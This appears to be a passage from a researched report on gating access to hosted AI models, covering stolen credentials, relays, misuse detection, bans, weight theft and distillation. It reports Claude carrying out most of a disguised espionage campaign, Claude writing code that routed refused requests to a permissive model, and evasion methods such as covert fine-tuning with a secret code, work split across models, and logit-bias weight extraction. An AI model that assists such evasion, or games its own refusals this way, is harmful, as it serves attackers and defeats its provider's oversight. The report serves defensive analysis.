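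Okta recommends requiring a passkey at sign-up, and says it hasn't yet seen one used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta sells passkey systems, but the reasoning is sound, because a fraudster can make up thousands of email addresses with a program more easily than they can acquire thousands of physical devices. Okta accepts that a determined person could still open an account.

Both checks also miss a relay's customers, because they apply to whoever opens the account and the customers never log in to Anthropic. To catch a relay, the provider has to notice that an account behaves as if many people were using it. Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse linked to Asian time zones, according to Okta, but later said it would remove the system because it had developed other methods.

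A customer who gets around a regional block still faces the classifiers, which run on Anthropic's servers. A relay that pools ordinary accounts provides only the ordinary public service. For someone planning a crime, its main advantages are anonymity and a supply of fresh accounts. These could greatly help attacks that need many attempts, such as UK AISI's automated jailbreak. Criminals and spies may already be using relays. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that Google's Mandiant unit named two relay tools among those used by a hacking group linked to China.

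### Storage: keys and sessions in stolen data

After a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session token, a string that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who copies the token may be able to use the account without the password, passkey or security code that the user needed to log in. Infostealers, a common kind of malware, collect these tokens from infected computers, along with saved passwords and API keys.

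In a follow-up study, Okta analysed a batch of stolen data that someone released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The table gives the four providers with the most session tokens in one common format.

| Provider | Session tokens | Not yet expired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 |
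| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 (73%) | 245 |

Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens depends on counting Google's tokens, which also cover email and everything else people do with a Google account. Anthropic's tokens are a better guide to AI accounts, and they turned up on about 7% of the machines. OpenAI stores most of its sessions in another format and accounted for most of the 2,937 encrypted login tokens that Okta counted separately.

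An unexpired token may still fail because the user has logged out or the provider has noticed the theft. Okta didn't report trying the tokens, but it did find 24 still-valid API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other AI services. That is few for nearly 6,000 machines, but Okta describes the batch as relatively small, and thieves give such data away to attract customers for their paid collections.

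Losing a single API key can be expensive. Okta cites an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen key, a software architect who received an unexpected $25,000 bill, and another organisation that lost nearly $1 million.

Developers sometimes publish their keys by accident, so thieves don't always need malware. According to Microsoft, a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to reach AI services, including Microsoft's own. The group then altered what the services would produce and sold access, with instructions for making forbidden content such as sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued in December 2024, and a court allowed it to seize a website that the group depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it accused of developing the group's tools.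 Legal action like this doesn't disable stolen keys, which keep working until somebody cancels them.

Storm-2139's customers were buying help with misuse as well as cheap computing. Stolen accounts are useful for misuse because the provider's records show the victim as the user. A stolen account from a trusted access programme would be even more dangerous, which is why vetted users face strict rules on keys and passkeys.

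Short-lived credentials, such as the temporary passes Anthropic recommends, make stolen data less valuable because most may have expired by the time a thief sells them. But programs often use a longer-lived secret to obtain these credentials, and if malware steals that secret too, the thief can get new ones.

Device binding goes further by tying the session to one machine. The browser keeps a cryptographic key on the device and must periodically prove that it still has the key, so a copied token soon stops working elsewhere. Google's Chrome browser for Windows has supported a version of this since March 2026, but each website must also add support, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage. Device binding doesn't help while malware is running on the victim's computer, because an attacker who controls that computer can send requests from it. Google had earlier tried encrypting the data stored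 in the browser, but the makers of infostealers soon found ways round it.

### Use: the systems in between

Many companies send all their employees' and programs' requests to an AI provider through a gateway, which is software that holds the company's API keys, tracks spending and records the requests. Employees log in to the gateway, and the gateway uses the company's key to log in to the provider. If a stranger gets into the gateway, their requests look to the provider like requests from a paying customer.

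LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that can connect to more than 100 AI providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. About 295 of them (9.6%) either accepted the software's default administrator key or required no key. Wiz also found a flaw that let strangers use the external tools connected to hundreds of the gateways, and it recorded attackers doing so. LiteLLM has since fixed the flaw, but the fix protects only those who install it.

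The 9.6% applies only to gateways exposed to the internet, since the scan wouldn't find those on a company's internal network. Some of the exposed gateways may have been forgotten experiments without a working provider key. Even so, a weak login is particularly dangerous on a gateway, because a gateway can hold keys to every AI service the company uses.

Criminals search for exposed AI systems automatically. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a campaign that their company, Pillar Security, recorded using fake AI systems set up to attract attackers. These decoys logged 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Bots searched the internet for exposed systems, and computers linked to an online marketplace then tested the systems the bots had found, usually within two to eight hours. The marketplace offered access to more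 than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60% and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

The 35,000 sessions were attacks on decoys, so they show that anyone who leaves an AI system open can expect attempts to break in, but not how many real systems the campaign broke into or how much access it sold. They also weren't all part of the resale business. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate group, which was looking for connections from AI systems to companies' files and databases. Many of the systems that attackers search for run open-weight models on a company's own hardware. Someone who breaks into one of those steals computing time but doesn't gain a capability that a provider had restricted.

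Cohen and Fogel say that requiring a login stops opportunistic attacks of this kind, which is plausible because the attackers look for the easiest targets. It does not stop someone who has stolen a valid login. A company also cannot put a login on a customer-service chatbot meant for the public, and Lenhard found that relays also send their customers' requests through poorly restricted chatbots. Rate limits and a narrow range of permitted subjects make such a chatbot less useful to a relay, but they also make it somewhat less helpful to real customers with unusual questions.

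Several of the protections described earlier don't work once a stranger is inside the gateway. OpenAI's rule about registered network addresses doesn't help, because a request sent through the customer's own gateway comes from a registered address. Temporary passes don't help either, because the gateway collects a new pass whenever it needs one. The provider has to either rely on the customer to secure the gateway or notice that the requests have changed.

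Relays use gateways too. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services they studied ran on the same open-source gateway software or a version derived from it. Features that help an honest company, such as spreading requests over many keys and retrying when one fails, also help a reseller whose accounts keep getting banned.

### Revocation: cancelling access in time

A provider can cancel a credential in seconds, but first it has to learn that the wrong person is using it. The Mythos Preview group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests but doesn't prove that it learned of the problem from outside. A few people building websites through an evaluation contractor's account would look much like evaluators trying out a new model.

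Theft is easier to spot when it changes how an account is used. A session might move to a new country, or a company's spending might rise tenfold overnight. Okta reports that some AI providers respond by logging the user out and removing the saved payment card. To avoid detection, thieves use special browsers and network connections that make them appear to be in the victim's location, and they can keep their usage low.

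Cancelling one of a relay's accounts has little lasting effect. Qian writes that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours, because the ban removes one account and leaves the rest of the pool and all the customers in place. Bans still raise the relay's costs, especially if each new account needs a different person to show an ID. But the provider still doesn't learn which customer sent a harmful request, and that customer may be using another account before anyone reviews the first one.

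Expiry dates help because they work even if nobody notices the theft. Spending caps can limit the use of stolen keys that are still valid. Willison wants AI companies to offer strict caps that shut off a key as soon as it reaches a limit set by its owner. That would protect developers from the enormous bills Okta describes and make stolen keys less valuable to resellers. It would do less to prevent serious misuse, since someone who needs help with a single attack might spend only a few dollars.

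## What happens when the misuser has a valid account?

A credential check establishes only whether someone is entitled to use an account, so it is working correctly when it admits a security tester with a valid account who plans to use the AI system to attack a hospital.

After a misuser logs in, the provider has to judge her by what she does. Classifiers can block single requests, but spotting a campaign requires stored logs and software that looks for patterns across an account's history. The same software can connect accounts that share a network address or reuse instructions. When it flags something, investigators read the conversations and decide whether to ban the user, warn the victims or tell the police.

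### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign that its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary hacking tools and wrote software that divided each attack into small jobs. They told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing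 the results and approving the attack. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. It hasn't published a start date, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. By then the group had taken data from victims' systems, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its network access to other teams. Banning the Claude accounts couldn't remove those teams from the victims' networks.

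### How providers find out

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them were discovered in different ways.

| Who was acting | What Claude did | How Anthropic noticed | Harm before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Wrote radio scripts and staff contracts, and scored employees' articles | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | Daily propaganda on a local radio station |
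| A political marketer in Kenya | Wrote batches of 50 posts that imitated spontaneous public opinion | Tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own service | Little, since the posts reached almost no real people |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Wrote guidance software for a rocket | Its own investigation | A test launch, which seems to have failed |
| A producer of fake news in Bangladesh | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Its own investigation | Videos on three platforms, with no sign of a wide audience |

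Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often its systems miss misuse. But two of these four were discovered only after an outside tip.

Other users revealed their misuse in their prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT and the API to write advertisements, flirt with Indonesian men and translate messages between staff. One user who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI thinks the network was defrauding hundreds of people a month before its accounts were banned, though the evidence comes mostly from the scammers' own messages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese propagandists who had ChatGPT edit their internal reports, including one about avoiding Facebook's detection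 systems. Misusers who reveal less about themselves are presumably harder to find.

Neither company usually publishes how long an account ran before its ban, but Anthropic's cases contain a few clues. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, were taking a software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. A provider that reacts within days would have interrupted the researcher but been too late to stop the theft.

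*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample leaves out everyone Anthropic didn't catch.

Their results also show why counting suspicious requests is a poor way to find the most dangerous users. The median account used Claude for 16 hacking techniques. The 2025 espionage group used 30 and got the maximum risk score, but several accounts rated low risk used more. The group stood out because it linked its techniques into a largely automatic attack.

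### Why the pieces look harmless

Network administrators routinely scan their own systems, test passwords and summarise databases. An attacker can break in and steal data by doing the same three things in sequence without the owner's permission. A classifier that checks a single request can't detect the sequence, and the request rarely contains evidence about permission.

An Iranian group that Anthropic banned used Claude while building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the group divided the work into small web-development tasks and spread them over later sessions. In another case, a Chinese company filled more than 20 dating apps with over 4,700 fake people. Claude played them in conversations with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play,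 and Claude's instructions didn't reveal that the company was charging users who thought they were talking to a human. The fraud was much easier to recognise from the number of conversations and the way the apps made money.

Dividing work among accounts hides the pattern further, because each account has only part of the history. The Bangladeshi producer rotated through 29 accounts. The provider can reconstruct an operation like that only if something links the accounts, such as an identical prompt or the same set of output files.

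A misuser can also divide the work among models from different companies. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested a method in which a strong model with good refusals handles the difficult but innocent parts of a task, and a weaker model with few refusals handles the easy but harmful parts. In an automated version, the weak model wrote harmless questions for the strong one, then used the answers to complete the original task. The combinations produced hacking scripts and deliberately insecure code much more often than either model alone. The strong model never had to write anything harmful, so better refusals wouldn't have solved the problem.

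Providers have since found people combining models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. In 2026, Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude and sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests Claude was likely to refuse. The developer later added an automatic test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of that code, because the developer had described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

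No company sees all of an operation like this, so companies have good reason to share what they find. OpenAI's tip about Kenya led Anthropic to an account it might otherwise have missed. Sharing can't help with work the misuser does with an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Customers who fine-tune a hosted model

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples. This changes the model's weights, even though they stay on the server, and can weaken its learned refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less.

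A provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect a customer's training examples and test the finished model before releasing it. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), by Halawi, Wei and colleagues, describes a way to evade both checks. They taught GPT-4 a secret code, then trained it on harmful questions and answers written in that code. Each example looked harmless, and the finished model passed the safety tests because it still refused harmful questions in plain English. When they asked harmful questions in the code, it complied 99% of the time.

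When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024, it said it would keep running automated safety tests on customers' models and monitor how people used them. Monitoring helps because a model that passes the tests may still produce streams of unreadable text for one customer. It works less well if the customer has trained the model on information the monitoring system lacks. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, an essay about hosted models, raises this problem and suggests offering fine-tuning of powerful models only to large companies under contract. If a problem is found later, the provider can still delete the fine-tuned model.

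### Insiders at vetted organisations

The spies of 2025 had to pretend that they worked for security companies, but an employee of a firm with Red Team Access already works for one. The firm's account permits attack code and its history is full of attacks, so one more is unlikely to look suspicious. The contractor's employee in the Mythos Preview case shared access with outsiders, but an insider can also do harm alone.

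Some of the people Anthropic caught had backgrounds that might have impressed a reviewer. It identified two university students in a Chinese group that targeted about 50 organisations. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same criminal had broken into and extorted. Anthropic accepts credits for reported flaws as one form of proof from testing firms, but this case shows that someone who earns them may also be committing crimes.

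Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's 2026 report, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but few organisations had access to Mythos at the time, and a careful insider is among the users least likely to get caught.

The insider's employer can check whether a target appears in a signed contract, which the provider usually can't do. Each day, the firm could compare the model's logs with its list of approved tests and investigate any target not on the list. This wouldn't catch an employee who steals data from a client during an approved test. To catch that, the firm would need a second person to review the work. The provider would also need logs that identify individual users, so that it could ban one employee without cutting off the rest.

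### What a ban achieves

Suppose a misuser completes 200 harmful tasks a day. If the provider takes 10 days to ban the account, the misuser completes 2,000 tasks. If it takes two days, the total falls to 400.

But the misuser may open another account. The table uses invented figures to show how many tasks they would complete over 60 days, depending on how soon each ban comes and how long they take to return. Without bans, they would complete 12,000.

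| | Returns 2 days after each ban | Returns 20 days after each ban |
|---|---|---|
| Each ban comes after 10 days | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Each ban comes after 2 days | 6,000 | 1,200 |

If the misuser can return in two days, detecting them five times as fast prevents only 40% of the tasks, though it forces them to use 15 accounts instead of five. Making it harder to return helps more in this example, and doing both prevents 88% of the tasks. A relay's customer loses no time unless the provider bans the relay's whole pool of accounts at once.

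Misusers can return quickly after a ban. The platform for virologists came to light in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator regained access within days and was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

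Bans can also come too late to stop the misuse. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system runs local models on local computers, so it doesn't need Claude. Other misusers can manage without the model from the start. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead.

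Even so, account-level control has advantages. Anthropic used its logs to warn victims of the 2025 espionage campaign and give evidence to the authorities. A provider can also improve its safeguards after a failure, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity classifiers after that campaign. It has since launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. A banned user has to find a new identity and rework their tools to avoid whatever the provider now blocks.

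### Telling the police

A user may still be dangerous after a service bans their account. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user for violent content. Human reviewers banned the account but decided that it didn't show the "credible and imminent planning" required for a report to the police. The user later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company found a second account only after the attacker's name became public, even though it had a system for detecting banned users who return.

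OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred to law enforcement. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. A referral in March 2026 seems to have worked. A man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI alerted the FBI, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). Police arrested him and he pleaded guilty.

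OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A lower threshold for referral will catch more real threats, but it will also send police to more people who were only venting and create more work for reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it must read.

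### When one success is enough

Unreliable monitoring can still work if the offender needs many answers. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* gives the example of a would-be bioterrorist who needs 100. If the provider has a 5% chance of catching each request, its chance of catching the person is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The same monitoring would catch someone who needs 10 answers only 40% of the time, and someone who needs one answer 5% of the time.

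The calculation treats each request as a separate chance of detection, but a disguise that fools the monitoring system once may fool it every time. The provider also has to act before the misuser gets the last answer, which is difficult if reviewers have a backlog. Even with a 99.4% chance of catching each misuser, at least one would probably get through if 200 tried. The essay suggests shutting down the service or tightening the monitoring if more than three investigations into attempted bioweapons are open at once.

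For cybercrime, the essay estimates that a provider might keep damage below $100 million if no more than 100,000 harmful requests get through. That leaves much more room for error, at least when each crime does only a little damage. There would be less room with an attack on a power grid, because a single one could do great damage.

The number of answers a weapon-maker would need is therefore crucial. The essay assumes hundreds, on the grounds that a novice would need many hours of advice, but acknowledges that a few exceptionally good answers might be enough. That seems more plausible as models take on longer tasks. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The proposed work aimed to weaken a virus, and the classifiers allowed it, but a harmful project could move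 just as fast.

If a few answers could cause a disaster, the provider has to withhold them, because banning the user afterwards would be too late. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes. But an approved scientist who decided to misuse those capabilities might need only one productive session.

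## Can the model be copied or stolen despite the gate?

Bans, classifiers and cancelled keys don't work against someone who has their own copy of the model. An attacker could get one by stealing the weights from the provider's servers. A customer could also use the API to calculate some of the weights from the model's outputs, or to train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Theft would give the attacker the complete model, but distillation is the only one of these methods known to happen on a large scale.

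### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the product of an entire training run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, but RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights because it takes up little space and many employees know it.

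RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights. They include exploiting software flaws, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong protection against one method doesn't make up for weak protection against another. For example, if a researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, a thief can take that copy instead of the well-guarded one.

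RAND then described five security levels, each designed to withstand more capable attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without reading them directly |
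| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, about 100 security staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, or inside specialised secure hardware |

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Researchers have since published a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), but companies still have to build what it describes.

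AI companies generally don't say which level they have reached. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. If that is right, many of them had little protection against a dishonest employee, because RAND didn't design SL2 to stop insiders.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against them, including the chief executive. It names SL4 as a recommended standard, but this doesn't mean Anthropic has reached it. In November, the company decided to delay training a model, partly to improve security, which suggests that it wasn't satisfied with its own protection.

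Encryption protects model weights in storage, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to run the model. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment. In 2024, GPU versions were still new and didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

### How limits on outgoing data work

A model's weights take up far more space than its answers, so a provider can slow down a thief by limiting how much data leaves its servers. If the weights take up 1,000 GB and the limit is 10 GB a day, copying them would take 100 days even if the thief could use the whole allowance, and the provider might notice in that time.

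However, a thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight using 16 bits, but RAND notes that models still work reasonably well with 4, which would shrink a 1,000 GB file to 250 GB. Many models also use only some of their weights for each token, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is no more than a tenth of its full size.

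RAND's suggested limits are much stricter than 10 GB a day. At SL3, its example limit for researchers who run their own code on the weights is less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, a limit of about 5% a year covers all connections to a protected set of servers. The provider enforces the SL4 limit in hardware, for instance with cables of limited capacity, so an intruder can't raise it by changing the software. The table shows how long a thief would need if the full weights took up 1,000 GB.

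| What the thief needs | 10 GB a day | 5% a year (50 GB) | 1% a year (10 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights (1,000 GB) | 100 days | 20 years | 100 years |
| All the weights at 4 bits each (250 GB) | 25 days | 5 years | 25 years |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits each (62.5 GB) | About 6 days | 15 months | About 6 years |

Some of the experts thought these limits would be extremely useful and easy to work within, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. A popular service could exceed them. If an average answer has 1,000 tokens and each token takes about four bytes, 13 million answers add up to 52 GB, slightly more than the SL4 allowance for a year. A provider could run many protected sets of servers, each with its own allowance, but a thief who got into several could copy a different part of the weights from each.

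Output limits for researchers also become less effective as more people get access. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to extract a 1,000 GB model file. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months, or in two months if a tenth of the file was enough. Some of RAND's experts wanted to restrict access to a few dozen people for this kind of reason, but others thought that impractical or unnecessary.

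### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

In 2024, RAND knew of one clear leak of a leading model's weights, that of Meta's LLaMA, and one debatable case involving the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. By early December 2026, no developer appeared to have confirmed the theft of a leading hosted model's weights.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state operations they knew about had never become public. A government that stole a model would have good reason to use it quietly, and the developer might not know about the theft. A criminal would be more likely to reveal the theft by selling or publishing the weights.

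A rival could also steal the knowledge needed to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can sometimes pass on an important idea in a short conversation. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent that. But the rival would still need the computers and data to train the model, while someone who had the finished weights would not.

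### Calculating weights from the API's outputs

Customers can learn something about a model's weights through ordinary API requests, without breaking into a server. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* how to recover one layer of several commercial models this way.

They targeted the last layer. To choose the next token, a language model first turns the prompt into a list of *h* numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, *W*, to produce one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

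scores = *W* × (list of *h* numbers)

The vocabulary size *l* is much larger than *h*. In the largest LLaMA model, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 8,192. Each list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns of *W*, so if *h* were only 2, two different lists would usually be enough to build every other list the model could produce, even with a vocabulary of 32,000. An attacker can send random prompts until each new list is a mixture of earlier ones, and the number of lists needed to reach that point reveals *h*.

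The attacker can also use the same lists to recover *W* × *G*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. More requests can't completely remove the uncertainty about *G*, because different versions of *W* can give the same scores if the earlier layers change to match.

Commercial APIs didn't provide the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens. An attacker could add a large bias to an unlikely token to push it into the visible results. A log-probability is a token's score minus an amount that is the same for every token in that result, so the attacker could compare the unlikely token with a reference token in the same result, subtract the bias and find the difference between their original scores. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave the full list, apart from a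 constant shared by every score.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found GPT-3.5-Turbo's hidden dimension, *h*, for under $200 and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI gave permission for the extraction and confirmed that it worked, and the researchers then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

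The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA model, it contains about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. Nobody could run the model with that layer alone. The attack depends on the simple multiplication at the end of the model, and earlier methods for recovering deeper layers don't work on large language models. Attackers can recover more of a split model because they see the activations passing between its parts.

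*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), published three months later, describes how researchers imitated commercial models without trying to recover their weights. The targets were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that a search engine can compare with those of other texts. The researchers trained open models to produce results similar to those of OpenAI's and Cohere's models, and trained one model to imitate both companies' systems. Changing how the API reports probabilities wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker uses the output that customers pay for.

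### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation works similarly for chatbots. A strong "teacher" model produces the answers used to train a weaker "student". AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using the technique to build competing models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

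| Company | Exchanges | What it was trying to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, understanding of images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

The companies collected more than finished answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to an answer, which gave it examples of step-by-step thinking. It also had Claude grade answers so that it could train a student model on the grades through reinforcement learning. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic discovered its campaign, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

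Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month, which a busy programmer could easily send. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account wouldn't affect an average account in these campaigns. A limit of 300 would affect many honest customers, and the companies could still collect the same amount of data with about 53,000 accounts.

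Some accounts differed greatly from the average. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. Limits on individual accounts would have been more useful against Moonshot. But resellers made some accounts harder to recognise by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

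The provider has to compare accounts to find such a campaign. Anthropic looked for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and variations of the same prompt. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. This request is ordinary from one person but looks suspicious when it arrives tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. RAND had recommended in 2024 that companies look for unusual activity across all users as well as within each account, because an attacker could create many fictitious users.

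Anthropic expressed "high confidence" about who was responsible. It said technical data linked some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It didn't publish the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. Other American developers also reported distillation attacks in early 2026. Google described one involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

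### The American accusations and the Chinese reply

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three months before the accusation.

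The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, based partly on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies thought the data was valuable, but not how much it improved their models. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original versions of R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so no gate could have kept Moonshot from using it.

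Chinese officials had already responded to such complaints when they met American officials in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to an American official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but that doesn't answer the complaint that companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the terms of service.

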